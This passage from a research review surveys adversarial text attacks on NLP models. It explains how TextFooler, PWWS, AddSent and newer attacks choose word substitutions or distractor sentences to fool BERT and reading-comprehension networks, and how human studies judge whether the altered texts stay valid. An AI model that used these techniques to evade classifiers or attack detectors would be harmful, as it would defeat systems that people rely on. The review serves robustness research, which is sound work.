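| Fake news | 885 | 96.7 → 15.9 | 97.8 → 19.3 | 11.7% | 4,403 |

BERT was only slightly harder to fool than a network from 2014. The fake news classifiers were the hardest to fool because TextFooler could easily make real news look fake but could seldom make fake news look real.

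Most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in MR but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The sentence comparison weakens the attack only slightly. Without it, accuracy on MR fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, but the substitutes included nonsense such as "faces are very diction" for "faces are very expressive". In the paper's human evaluation, labels for the original and altered MR reviews agreed 92% of the time, though later audits found the synonyms less acceptable.

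Texts that TextFooler alters rarely fool other models. The other two networks correctly classified about 85% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. AddAny's texts also rarely fool other models, perhaps because both searches stop as soon as they fool one particular model.

### Weighing the word and its substitute together

TextFooler ranks the words before it knows whether they have useful synonyms. PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, finds the most damaging substitute for every word first. It then orders the words by

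$$H_i = \mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

$S_i$ is the drop in confidence when an unknown token replaces word $i$, and $\Delta P_i$ is the drop when the best substitute replaces it. A word with a high $S_i$ therefore ranks lower if its synonyms barely reduce confidence.

On IMDB, PWWS reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. Ordering the words by $S$ alone reduced accuracy only to 9.6% and required replacing 14.4% of the words. On AG's News, PWWS left a similar network at 56.7% accuracy, while TextFooler reduced Kim's network to 1.5%. The networks were not identical, but much of the difference probably arises because PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which lists only a few for most words.

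PWWS also replaces names and numbers with the most frequent one of the same type in texts from other categories, which can change the facts a text states. One scathing IMDB review rates a film "1/10". The program's only edit was to substitute the number 7, which made the rating either 1/7 or 7, depending on how the program split the text. The network's output went from 82.8% negative to 89.8% positive.

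### Labour, queries and safeguards

| Attack | Human work | Queries to the model | Safeguard for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | Up to eight crowdworkers per question | At most 5 per question | Three people check each sentence |
| AddAny | None | Up to about 5,400 per question | The original passage stays intact |
| Hand edits of classified texts | About 15 minutes per text | One per word, plus the editor's trials | The editor's judgement |
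| Paraphrase rules | Vetting a short list of rules | Many to find a rule, none to apply it | Translation score, then a person |
| Letter rules | None | Many to find a rule, none to apply it | At most five edits |
| TextFooler | None | 166 for a 20-word review, against BERT | Part of speech, word and sentence similarity |
| PWWS | None | One per word and per possible substitute, then one per replacement | Dictionary synonyms, names of the same type |

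Automation made it possible to measure success rates, which Liang and colleagues' 26 examples could not provide. Automated attacks can also require few queries. TextFooler needs about 20 queries to rank the words of a 20-word review and uses the rest to test substitutes. Its total is far lower than AddAny's can be, because TextFooler starts from words that already influence the classifier.

Automatic word replacement has a weaker safeguard than AddSent, whose three human checkers read every sentence. TextFooler and PWWS accept any edit that passes their numerical or dictionary tests. Those tests matter more for a synonym attack than they would for AddAny, because replacing a word removes part of the original text.

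### Standard tests in 2026

Researchers now usually run these attacks from TextAttack, a software library that divides each one into a way of changing words, a set of constraints and a search method. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses TextFooler, PWWS and two other attacks to test a program that detects altered texts. *ZeroGAR* (2026) tests models that classify linked documents. Its main text attack uses a language model to write the replacements, but the researchers added TextFooler and PWWS because the generated text could be too conspicuous.

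TextFooler is no longer the strongest attack of its kind. *WADBERT* (2026) tested a BERT-based detector of attacks on websites against four black-box word attacks. The detector kept between 63% and 84% accuracy, and TextFooler succeeded least often. Similarity scores are also less informative for web requests, because a synonym can break the request or disable the attack it carries.

Newer methods often use a language model to generate the words. BAE hides a word and uses BERT to predict what would fit the gap. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares BAE and another attack, A2T, with the researchers' own GAversary, which evolves whole sets of replacements.

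| Dataset and network | Accuracy before | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, convolutional | 76.8 | 44.3 | 27.6 | 5.8 |
| MR, BERT | 84.2 | 59.8 | 36.5 | 19.5 |
| AG's News, convolutional | 91.6 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 56.9 |
| AG's News, BERT | 95.1 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 73.2 |

GAversary did the most damage, but it changed about 21% of the words in MR, compared with 12–14% for BAE and A2T. It checks neither part of speech nor sentence similarity, and it sometimes replaced "the" with "per". BAE chooses words that fit the context but may not keep the original meaning. In a favourable review, for example, it changed "powerful" to "short". A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news report.

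The limits on an attack affect the result at least as much as the classifier does. BERT's accuracy on AG's News was 82.9% under A2T, which used 27 queries per article, and 12.5% under TextFooler, which used 357. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) also found that models that rank search results or score chatbot answers looked misleadingly robust under lower limits, so they allowed up to 512 rounds of edits.

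BERT dates from 2018, so *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about current classifiers. It tests "decision models", which read an instruction and a list of options and return a choice or a score. Lan and colleagues altered texts to fool one of these models, Jev, using TextFooler and seven other methods that change letters, words, whole sentences or sensor readings. They then gave the same altered texts to five other models. They counted an attack as successful if any altered version of a text caused an error, so the results do not show the effect of word replacement alone.

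By that measure, the attacks succeeded on 69.7% of the texts that Jev had classified correctly, and on 39–52% for the other models. Jev failed on 93.9% of short film reviews when it chose between labels, but on only 3.3% of requests when it selected a software function for each.

Lan and colleagues also had two language models answer every altered text without seeing the correct answer. When they counted only errors on texts that both language models answered correctly, Jev's failure rate fell from 69.7% to 36.6%, and the other models' rates fell to 12.5–22.5%. This check may have excluded some valid texts that a language model got wrong. But on a task of choosing the more relevant passage, it reduced Jev's failure rate from 98.0% to 20.4%, so most of Jev's apparent failures there may have come from edits that changed the correct answer or made it unclear.

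## Do human readers still see the same meaning?

A wrong answer to an altered text counts against a model only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Researchers often say that an attack "preserves meaning", but they may be claiming that the correct answer or label is unchanged, that the text still means the same thing, or that readers don't notice the edit.

A word substitution can preserve a text's meaning, natural appearance or correct label without necessarily preserving the others. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a line from Shakespeare. Replacing "a summer's day" with "a winter's day" changes the meaning without looking odd, while replacing "Shall I" with "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning but looks suspicious. Even a good synonym can change the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" and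 the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time.

AddSent adds a sentence to the passage and requires only that the correct answer stay the same. The passage therefore no longer says exactly the same thing, and Jia and Liang never claimed that readers would overlook the addition. Liang and colleagues claimed that their edited texts met three requirements: the meaning stays the same, people can still classify the text correctly without much effort, and the edits don't attract attention.

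Their forged facts don't meet the requirement about semantics. For example, the edited article on the Lionceau keeps its category but gains a false statement. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) sets a looser standard. An altered text is valid if readers perceive the same "semantic properties of interest" as before, and natural if they think a person wrote it. The Lionceau article is valid by this standard if the property of interest is its category.

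### People reading AddSent passages

Jia and Liang gave the original and altered passages to crowdworkers. Three workers answered each question by copying words from the passage. Jia and Liang used the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three differed.

| F1 | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Average of the sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

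The crowdworkers' loss of 13.1 points under AddSent looks too large for an attack that supposedly leaves people unaffected. Much of it comes from the scoring, because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a passage. Suppose that each reading is correct 92.6% of the time, whatever the passage says, and that errors are independent. The chance that five readings are all correct is then

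$$0.926^5 \approx 0.68$$

so readers who never fell for a distractor would still seem to get much worse.

Most questions had fewer than five approved versions. With the earlier estimates of a little over three versions for each of 787 questions and none for the other 213, the same calculation gives about 81, close to the 79.5 that Jia and Liang measured. The calculation overstates the effect of the scoring, though, because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions.

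AddOneSent avoids the problem by using one version per question, so Jia and Liang considered it the better test of human readers. The crowdworkers' scores fell by 3.4 points and the models' by 28.8. If 213 questions had no distractor, the crowdworkers' scores fell by about 4 points on the questions that had one.

Jia and Liang also examined the cases where people answered correctly on the original passage but incorrectly under AddSent. Only 27.3% of these wrong answers came from the distractor, whereas nearly all of the models' wrong answers did. Applied to the 13.1-point loss, that share is 3.6 points, about the same as the loss under AddOneSent. The distractors therefore occasionally mislead people, but far less often than they mislead the models.

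These scores don't show whether a particular distractor gives a second correct answer. Jia and Liang found only the "Islamic" contradiction when they read 100 AddSent failures, as described earlier. They also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures under AddAny and found no contradictions, so the true rate is probably below 3%. AddAny's search doesn't prevent a string from contradicting the answer, but its strings are gibberish and assert nothing.

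AddAny has no human score because a search that needs thousands of answers per question can't be run on people. Jia and Liang didn't report testing whether gibberish at the end of a passage distracts human readers, though they could have shown people the strings found for a model.

### The 23-student study

Liang and colleagues recruited 23 students at their university who knew nothing about the project. Each student read 20 texts, ten of which contained edits, without knowing which ones. The students chose a category for each text and, if they thought someone had tampered with it, marked where.

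Human readers classified 94.2% of the original texts and 94.8% of the altered texts correctly. They marked 240 places as altered, but only 12 were real edits, or 2% of the 594 edits in the texts they read.

With 230 readings of each kind, the difference in accuracy is only one or two answers. A study of this size could easily miss a loss of three or four percentage points, but would be unlikely to miss a large one. This is fairly good evidence that people can still recognise the category of a text that the network misclassifies.

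Liang and colleagues' result may not extend to other kinds of text. They don't say which dataset they used. If it was DBpedia, as in their main evaluation, the result is weak evidence about product reviews, whose correct label is easier to change.

The altered texts shown to the students averaged 2.6 edits each, whereas the attacks in the main evaluation inserted, modified or removed an average of 4.1 phrases. Liang and colleagues may have counted a forged fact as one edit even if it contained several HTPs, or they may have shown the students texts with fewer edits.

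The students seem to have been guessing where the edits were, since 95% of their marks were on unedited text. The edits may have been subtle, but the original texts may also have made them harder to spot. DBpedia summaries often look damaged even before editing. The one about *Maisie* breaks off after "In Mary C." and then repeats the film's title. The students were at a Chinese university and the published examples are in English, so most were probably reading in a second language. Native speakers reading cleaner texts might have found more edits.

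Liang and colleagues didn't show the students the altered texts alongside the originals or ask whether the two meant the same thing. The study therefore supports the claims about category and detection but doesn't test the claim that the meaning is unchanged. The forged facts contradict that claim because they add false information to the text.

### Complaints about unnatural text

Researchers who designed attacks also criticised how each other's texts read. Liang and colleagues objected that AddSent's sentences tend to be "incompatible with the whole target paragraph". They evidently meant that the sentences are off topic, not that they contradict the correct answer. The criticism is fair, since a sentence about a "Champ Bowl" has no place in an article about the Super Bowl. But a model should still answer correctly, because a reader can ignore an irrelevant sentence.

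Jin and colleagues, who designed TextFooler, wrote that inserting and removing phrases, as Liang and colleagues did, produces unnatural sentences. Some of the published examples support this claim, such as the film review that refers to "last boring summer", but the sentence about Cameron Crowe reads normally. Jin and colleagues reported no measurements to support the claim, and the students' failure to find the edits is weak evidence against it.

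"Is BERT Really Robust?", the paper that introduced TextFooler, sets three requirements for an attack: people should still assign the same label, the meaning should be similar, and the text should be fluent. Its human evaluation of TextFooler used 100 film reviews from MR and 100 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two native English speakers completed each evaluation task.

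| Measure | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between labels for original and altered texts | 92% | 85% |
| Grammar rating from 1 to 5, original → altered | 4.22 → 4.01 | 4.50 → 4.27 |
| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The similarity score counts a "similar" pair as 1, an "ambiguous" pair as 0.5 and a "dissimilar" pair as 0. By these measures, TextFooler nearly met all three requirements. Other researchers asked a more direct question and got much worse results.

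### Asking whether the changes preserve the meaning

Morris and colleagues suspected that people would call two passages "similar" if they differed by only a few words, even when those words mattered to the meaning. So they instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed that an acceptable attack should average at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, which evolves sets of synonym replacements, averaged 2.70.

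In one example, TextFooler changed a review's description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT labelled the altered review negative, and many readers would also consider it negative.

LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 altered texts, the count of that error rose from 20 to 294. People who saw a shuffled mix of original MR sentences and ones altered by TextFooler could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

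Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for each pair of words and 0.98 for the whole text, based on human judgments, and used LanguageTool to reject ungrammatical edits. The table shows the results for attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | Rating for preserved meaning, original → stricter | Attack success, original → stricter |
|---|---|---|
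| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the attack succeeded on 53–87% of the texts in these datasets. Removing only the grammar check raised the success rate by at most about one percentage point.

The stricter limits also reversed the ranking of TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler had the higher published success rate because it accepted worse synonyms. Under equal limits, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, but it used at least 40 times as many queries.

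More than 5–14% of the texts may have a valid adversarial version, because a limit strict enough to exclude most bad replacements also excludes some good ones. BERT still misclassifies some texts after changes that preserve their meaning. One review advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" made BERT label it positive.

That edit only changes a word's ending, a kind of change that *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) identifies as a weak point of the stricter attack. LanguageTool misses some wrong verb forms, and many of the remaining adversarial examples consist of ungrammatical changes to word endings. Morris and colleagues reported no new grammatical errors, but this result was guaranteed because they had filtered the texts with the same checker. The 2022 paper attributes the problem mainly to how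 these attacks propose replacement words, which tighter limits can't fully correct.

### Rating one replacement at a time

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined individual word replacements. They ran four attacks on BERT using news articles and short business reviews, including BERT-Attack, which, like BAE, uses BERT itself to suggest words. For each attack, they showed crowdworkers 100 replacements as word pairs without context and another 100 in 11-word excerpts with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning.

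The wording of the instructions also mattered. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, perhaps because both words fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues added a note that fitting the context was not enough, and included pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" to identify careless workers.

| Attack | Average rating in context (1–7) | Replacements rated above 5 | Estimated valid attacks |
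|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

On this scale, 5 means "somewhat agree". PWWS averaged 3.83 for word pairs alone but 2.70 in context, because WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. BAE had the lowest ratings despite the strictest limit on sentence similarity, so a high similarity score evidently doesn't ensure that a replacement keeps the meaning.

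The last column is an estimate, since the workers never rated whole texts. Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if all its replacements were valid. If $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that replace $i$ words, and $q$ is the share of replacements rated as valid, then

$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 6% with two words and 1.4% with three.

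The formula treats replacements as independent. Hauser and colleagues thought this made their estimate of how many attacks are valid too high, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes than one. But if some texts have plenty of good synonyms and others have almost none, the valid replacements will cluster in the same texts, and more attacks will be valid than the formula predicts.

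Hauser and colleagues' conclusion that 96–99% of the attacks are invalid also depends on requiring the same meaning, not just the same label. A review can remain negative even if several replacements change its details. This partly explains why Jin and colleagues could still find 92% agreement on labels for MR. Hauser and colleagues' result is a serious objection to calling the replacements synonyms, but a weaker objection to counting the model's answers as errors.

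Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in how TextFooler checks similarity. After each replacement, it compares the text with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning can drift a little with every step. When they compared each version with the original, under the same numerical limits, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

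Both Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7, so the critics may have tested a looser attack than the one in the paper. Even 0.7 is well below the 0.9 that Morris and colleagues arrived at.

### Recounting successful attacks

Attack success is usually the share of correctly classified texts for which the attacker finds an edit that changes the model's output. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argued that this exaggerates the threat. They added two conditions: the correct label must stay the same, and the altered text must get past a program that looks for attacks. With $C$ as the set of texts that model $f$ originally classified correctly, $x'$ as the altered version of $x$, $y$ as the correct label and $d$ as the detector's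 verdict, their success rate is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y(x)]\;\mathbf{1}[y(x') = y(x)]\;\mathbf{1}[d(x') = \text{real}]$$

Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The usual measure has only the first of the three factors.

Gupta and colleagues tested five attacks on AG's News and on MNLI, a dataset with the same task as SNLI but more varied sentences. They sampled 100 examples from each and had the language model GPT-4 decide the correct labels of the altered texts. They also trained BERT-base as a detector to distinguish original texts from ones that TextFooler had altered. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of unaltered texts from MNLI and 0.8% from AG's News.

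The most striking change was for GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model. TextFooler succeeded on 94.9% of the MNLI examples by the usual measure, but on 6% by the new one.

Much of that drop comes from the detector rather than from changes in meaning. On MNLI, TextFooler's edits changed the correct label in about 40% of cases, averaged over 19 models. If the rate for GPT2-XL was similar, over half of the examples would still have been valid successes without a detector, so the detector, which was trained on this attack, must have removed most of those. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for edits that fool both it and the model, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test this.

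The change in labels is the more relevant finding. On MNLI, the rate of label change was about 40% for the TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger attacks, higher for BAE, and lower for DeepWordBug, which alters letters. On AG's News, the rates ranged from 11% to 32%. Replacing one word can easily change whether one sentence follows from another, but a news story about sport is usually still about sport after a few bad synonyms.

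GPT-4's mistakes make these rates uncertain. Gupta and colleagues estimated that it mislabelled 10–20% of the texts. These errors could explain much of the apparent change on AG's News, but are unlikely to explain all of the 40% rate on MNLI. Usual success rates therefore overstate how often synonym attacks cause real errors, by more on some tasks than on others.

### A much lower figure for AddSent

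In *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (2026), Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro reported that people could correctly answer only 28% of a set of AddSent examples. This seems to contradict Jia and Liang, whose crowdworkers scored 89.2 F1 with a random distractor.

Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in edits that people make for ordinary reasons. They replaced SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history and found 210 altered passages that made at least one model fail. Two people answered the questions independently, and a third answered the ones they disagreed on. By majority vote, 86% of the examples were still answerable.

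For comparison, Wu and colleagues applied 16 artificial kinds of edit and took 50 failures of GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, for each. They mixed all 800 examples together before giving them to people. AddSent had the lowest share of correct human answers:

| Source of the edit | Answered correctly by people |
|---|---|
| Splitting words in two | 74% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 62% |
| Paraphrasing the whole passage | 48% |
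| AddSent | 28% |

The AddSent figure comes from only 50 examples, so the true value could plausibly be between about 17% and 42%. Even 42% is far below the 2017 result.

The two tests differed. Wu and colleagues put the distractor at the beginning of the passage. They describe it as a sentence with many words from the question. They don't mention crowdworkers repairing the sentences or rejecting contradictory ones, so they may have used raw output. They also used the format of SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. A distractor can seem to answer such a question, and a reader who accepts it will be marked wrong. People also find these questions hard without any edits. Of the 29 examples with ordinary Wikipedia edits that failed the human check, 26 had no answer in the passage.

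The choice of examples probably matters at least as much. Jia and Liang tested people on questions regardless of whether a model had failed on them, whereas Wu and colleagues used only GPT-3.5's failures. Suppose that 5 of 100 distractors actually answer the question, and that every model errs on those five. A weak model that also errs on 60% of the other 95 has 62 failures, of which 8% are invalid. A strong model that errs on only 5% of the other 95 has about ten failures on the same distractors, and about half of them are invalid.

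The comparison with Wikipedia edits is also less even than it looks. Wu and colleagues chose those 210 examples because they had fooled at least one of a group of older models, some of them quite small, while the artificial edits had to fool GPT-3.5. The stronger the model, the more of its remaining failures will be cases that people also get wrong, so we can't use a check of 100 failures by a 2017 model to judge the failures of a newer one.

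## Why the models were fooled

Jia and Liang looked at questions that their four main models had answered exactly right before the AddSent attack. In 96.6% of the cases where a model then failed, its new answer came from the added distractor sentence. This suggests that the models mistook the distractor for the answer. If the extra text had disrupted their reading of the whole passage, the wrong answers would have been scattered across it.

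BiDAF sometimes seems to have been only partly fooled. In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF network gave an answer of more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set. BiDAF predicts the first and last words of its answer separately. Jia and Liang suggest that the distractor sometimes changed the prediction for the last word but not the first, so the answer ran from the original text into the added sentence.

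### Exact phrases and short questions

The models stayed correct more often when the passage repeated a phrase from the question word for word. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words (a 4-gram) with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. When the true sentence contains such a phrase, the distractor rarely matches the question as closely, because AddSent replaces some of the question's words and rearranges others.

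The ensemble was also harder to fool on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. Jia and Liang attribute this to AddSent always changing at least one word of the question. In a long question, many other words still match, but changing one content word of a short question may make the distractor irrelevant. For example, "Who was Count of Melfi" became "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco", which keeps only "was" and "of".

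Part of the length effect may come from the roughly 213 of 1,000 questions that AddSent probably left without a distractor. Jia and Liang don't mention excluding them from this comparison. If the ensemble got its usual 73% of those exactly right, that makes about 155 successes. An F1 of 34.2 allows at most 342 exact answers, so nearly half of the successes may have been on unaltered passages. Questions with nothing to replace are probably short, which would produce a length effect even if distractors worked equally well at every length. This objection applies less to the 4-gram result, because short questions contain fewer 4-grams.

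Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, avoided the problem by analysing only cases with a distractor. They took 1,000 pairs of a question and an AddSent sentence, all on questions that a newer network, QANet, had answered correctly without the distractor. To measure how much each question word contributed to the answer, they used integrated gradients. This method starts from an empty question $x'$, moves in small steps to the real question $x$, and adds up the gradient of the answer's probability $F$ along the way:

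$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The contributions of the question's words add up to the difference in probability between the real question and the empty one. The distractor fooled QANet 37% of the time when it lacked a noun or adjective that had contributed strongly, and 60% of the time otherwise.

A distractor that lacks an important noun may also resemble the question less in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the noun mattered. Mudrakarta and colleagues' edited examples add a little evidence that it did. The sentence about the mayor of Bracco didn't fool QANet until they changed "Bracco" back to "Melfi". But they show only five such edits, and three of them also moved the sentence to the start of the passage.

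A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has used the whole question. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) used confidence to predict whether a model would resist every AddSent version of a question. The predictions were right 58.3% of the time, compared with 52.1% for always guessing the more common outcome.

### The right type of answer near the right words

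Some months before Jia and Liang's paper, *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) proposed that many SQuAD questions could be answered by finding a phrase of the expected type near words from the question. For example, one question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists several palaces and churches with their dates, and the date beside "St. Kazimierz Church" is the correct answer. The rule finds it because "when" calls for a date, even though the question seems to require combining the list with another sentence that discusses building.

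They built a network, FastQA, with this rule in mind. One of its inputs was a number for each word of the passage, 1 if the word also occurs in the question and 0 if not. Adding that number to a basic recurrent network raised its F1 from 58.2 to 71.8. A weighted version, which also counts related words and gives rare words more weight, raised it to 73.8 instead. The gains are so large partly because the basic network read the passage without information about the question. The finished FastQA reached 77.1 on the test set, close to the single BiDAF network's 77.3, although it lacked the elaborate layer that compares the question and passage word by word.

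Weissenborn and colleagues then read a sample of FastQA's answers. The rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence that the model followed the rule, since a careful reader would also choose a phrase of the right type near the question's words. One question asked for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno, in a passage that also gave the date of the record high. Ordinary Wikipedia text therefore contained a few distractors, but too few to stop a model that followed the rule from scoring well.

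AddSent can fool a model that looks for an answer of the right type near words from the question, because the sentence it inserts puts a fake answer of roughly that type among those words. Training on SQuAD also did little to teach models a stricter rule. Every question in version 1.1 has an answer in its passage, so a model only has to pick the best candidate and never has to reject them all.

A later experiment shows more directly how models can learn this shortcut from training data. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, trained BERT-base on SQuAD questions whose passages contained only one phrase of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. They then tested it on passages with several such phrases. On questions with numerical answers, the model scored 48.0 F1, compared with 80.5 when they mixed the two kinds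 of passage before training. The model could evidently learn to choose between numbers, but it did so much less well when its training passages never required it.

### Near matches in the Super Bowl example

Counting identical words doesn't explain every error. In the example from the first section, the question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" Apart from "name", which neither sentence contains, its content words line up as follows:

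| Question | Sentence about John Elway | Distractor about Jeff Dean |
|---|---|---|
| quarterback | (none) | Quarterback |
| 38 | 38 | 37 |
| Super | Super | Champ |
| Bowl | Bowl | Bowl |
| XXXIII | XXXIII | XXXIV |

The true sentence repeats four of the words and the distractor only two, so a model that counted exact matches would have answered "John Elway", but the BiDAF ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

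Approximate matching could reverse the result. Suppose an exact match counts as 1 and a near match, such as 37 for 38, counts as $s$. The true sentence scores 4 and the distractor scores $2 + 3s$, so the distractor scores higher when $s$ is above two-thirds. AddSent makes such near matches likely because it replaces names and numbers with words that are close to them in GloVe's vector space.

BiDAF's design makes this plausible. As Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) describe in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, its inputs are fixed GloVe vectors, combined with a second vector that a small convolutional network computes from each word's characters. "XXXIII" and "XXXIV" may therefore look alike in both. Recurrent layers then adjust the vectors to their context, and the network scores the similarity of every passage word $t$ to every question word $j$:

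$$S_{tj} = w^\top [h_t;\, u_j;\, h_t \circ u_j]$$

Here $h_t$ and $u_j$ are the two words' vectors, $\circ$ multiplies them number by number, and $w$ is a set of learned weights. One part of the network then weights each passage word by its highest similarity to any question word. This step does not require the matches to belong to the same statement.

Seo and colleagues also list the passage words whose vectors are closest to those of some question words. Both before and after the recurrent layers, "Seahawks" is close to "Broncos", "Ravens" and other football teams, and "January" is close to other months. After those layers, "who" is close to personal names, including "Elway", and "when" is close to years. The vectors therefore contain the information the network needs to match a question word to the right type of answer or to a similar word, such as another team or month.

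This explanation still needs to be tested. The list includes no ages or Roman numerals as question words, and the learned weights could in principle separate 37 from 38. The distractor also has the advantage of putting "Quarterback" directly before the name, whereas the true sentence never calls Elway a quarterback and places "38" thirteen words after his name. To understand the true sentence, a reader also has to connect "the past record" with the previous sentence, about the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl.

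BiDAF might also have given some of the words almost no weight. Mudrakarta and colleagues found this with QANet on another Super Bowl question, where "Super" contributed little to the answer and a distractor about a "Champ Bowl" fooled the model. Replacing 37 and XXXIV with more distant numbers would help distinguish the two explanations. The distractor should become less effective if near matches caused the error, but should work equally well if the network ignored the numbers.

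The need to connect sentences may also be why the Mnemonic Reader did better than the other models under AddSent. Jia and Liang thought its layer for relating distant parts of the passage might help it gather all the evidence for the correct answer, making it more confident in that answer than in the fake one. They didn't test a version without the layer, so some other difference between the models could be the reason.

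### Changing the question instead of the passage

If a model ignores part of a question, changing that part should leave its answer the same. Welbl and colleagues call this undersensitivity, which is essentially overstability applied to the question. When they asked the larger version of BERT what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, it correctly answered "San Mateo". When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", it gave the same answer, and the probability it assigned to that answer rose from 98% to 99%.

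The attack replaces names in the question with others of the same type, drawn at random from a collection that averages about 5,000 per type. It tries up to 256 candidates at each of up to six steps, and succeeds if the model gives its original answer with a higher probability than before. The model was trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, so it could decline to answer. The attack still succeeded on 54.7% of the questions the model had answered. In a sample of 100 successes, 84 of the new questions were well formed and required a different answer or none, which suggests that around 46% of attacks were both successful and valid.

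Several details fit the idea that models match types and keywords:

- Vulnerable questions averaged 12.3 words and symbols, compared with 11.1 for the others. Long questions were also the easier targets for AddSent.
- "What" questions were less common among the vulnerable ones (42.1%) than among the rest (56.4%). Welbl and colleagues suggest that "what" gives little indication of the answer's type, so the model has to use more of the question.
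- Place names were especially easy to swap, perhaps because they cluster together in word vectors.

The last point favours approximate matching, but "Robert Oppenheimer" is not a near neighbour of "Fort Caroline", so BERT seems to have ignored the name in at least some questions. When Welbl and colleagues trained BERT to reject questions with swapped names, its F1 under AddSent also rose, from 66.0 to 70.3, so the two attacks probably exploit some of the same weaknesses.

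### One word against the rest of the text

Text classifiers can also depend on a few words. When Liang and colleagues inserted "historic" into the article on Uganda's stock exchange, the character-level network's prediction changed from Company, with 99.7% confidence, to Building, with 88.6% confidence. That one word changed the odds between the two classes by a factor of at least about 2,600, from at least 332 to 1 for Company to at least 7.8 to 1 for Building.

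In a naive Bayes classifier, a word can do this only if it is 2,600 times as common in one category as in the other. "Historic" was influential 7,279 times in the 40,000 training articles on buildings. If it appeared roughly that many times there, it could appear only about three times in the 40,000 articles on companies to reach that ratio. It is surely more common than that, so the network seems to have given the word more weight than its frequency justifies.

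Training may do little to prevent this. In most encyclopedia articles, the typical words all point to the same category, so the network is seldom penalised for giving one of them too much weight. Once it classifies nearly all the training texts correctly, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, which tends to increase the weights further. An attack puts one strong cue for a building in an article about bonds and trading, a combination that rarely appears in the training texts.

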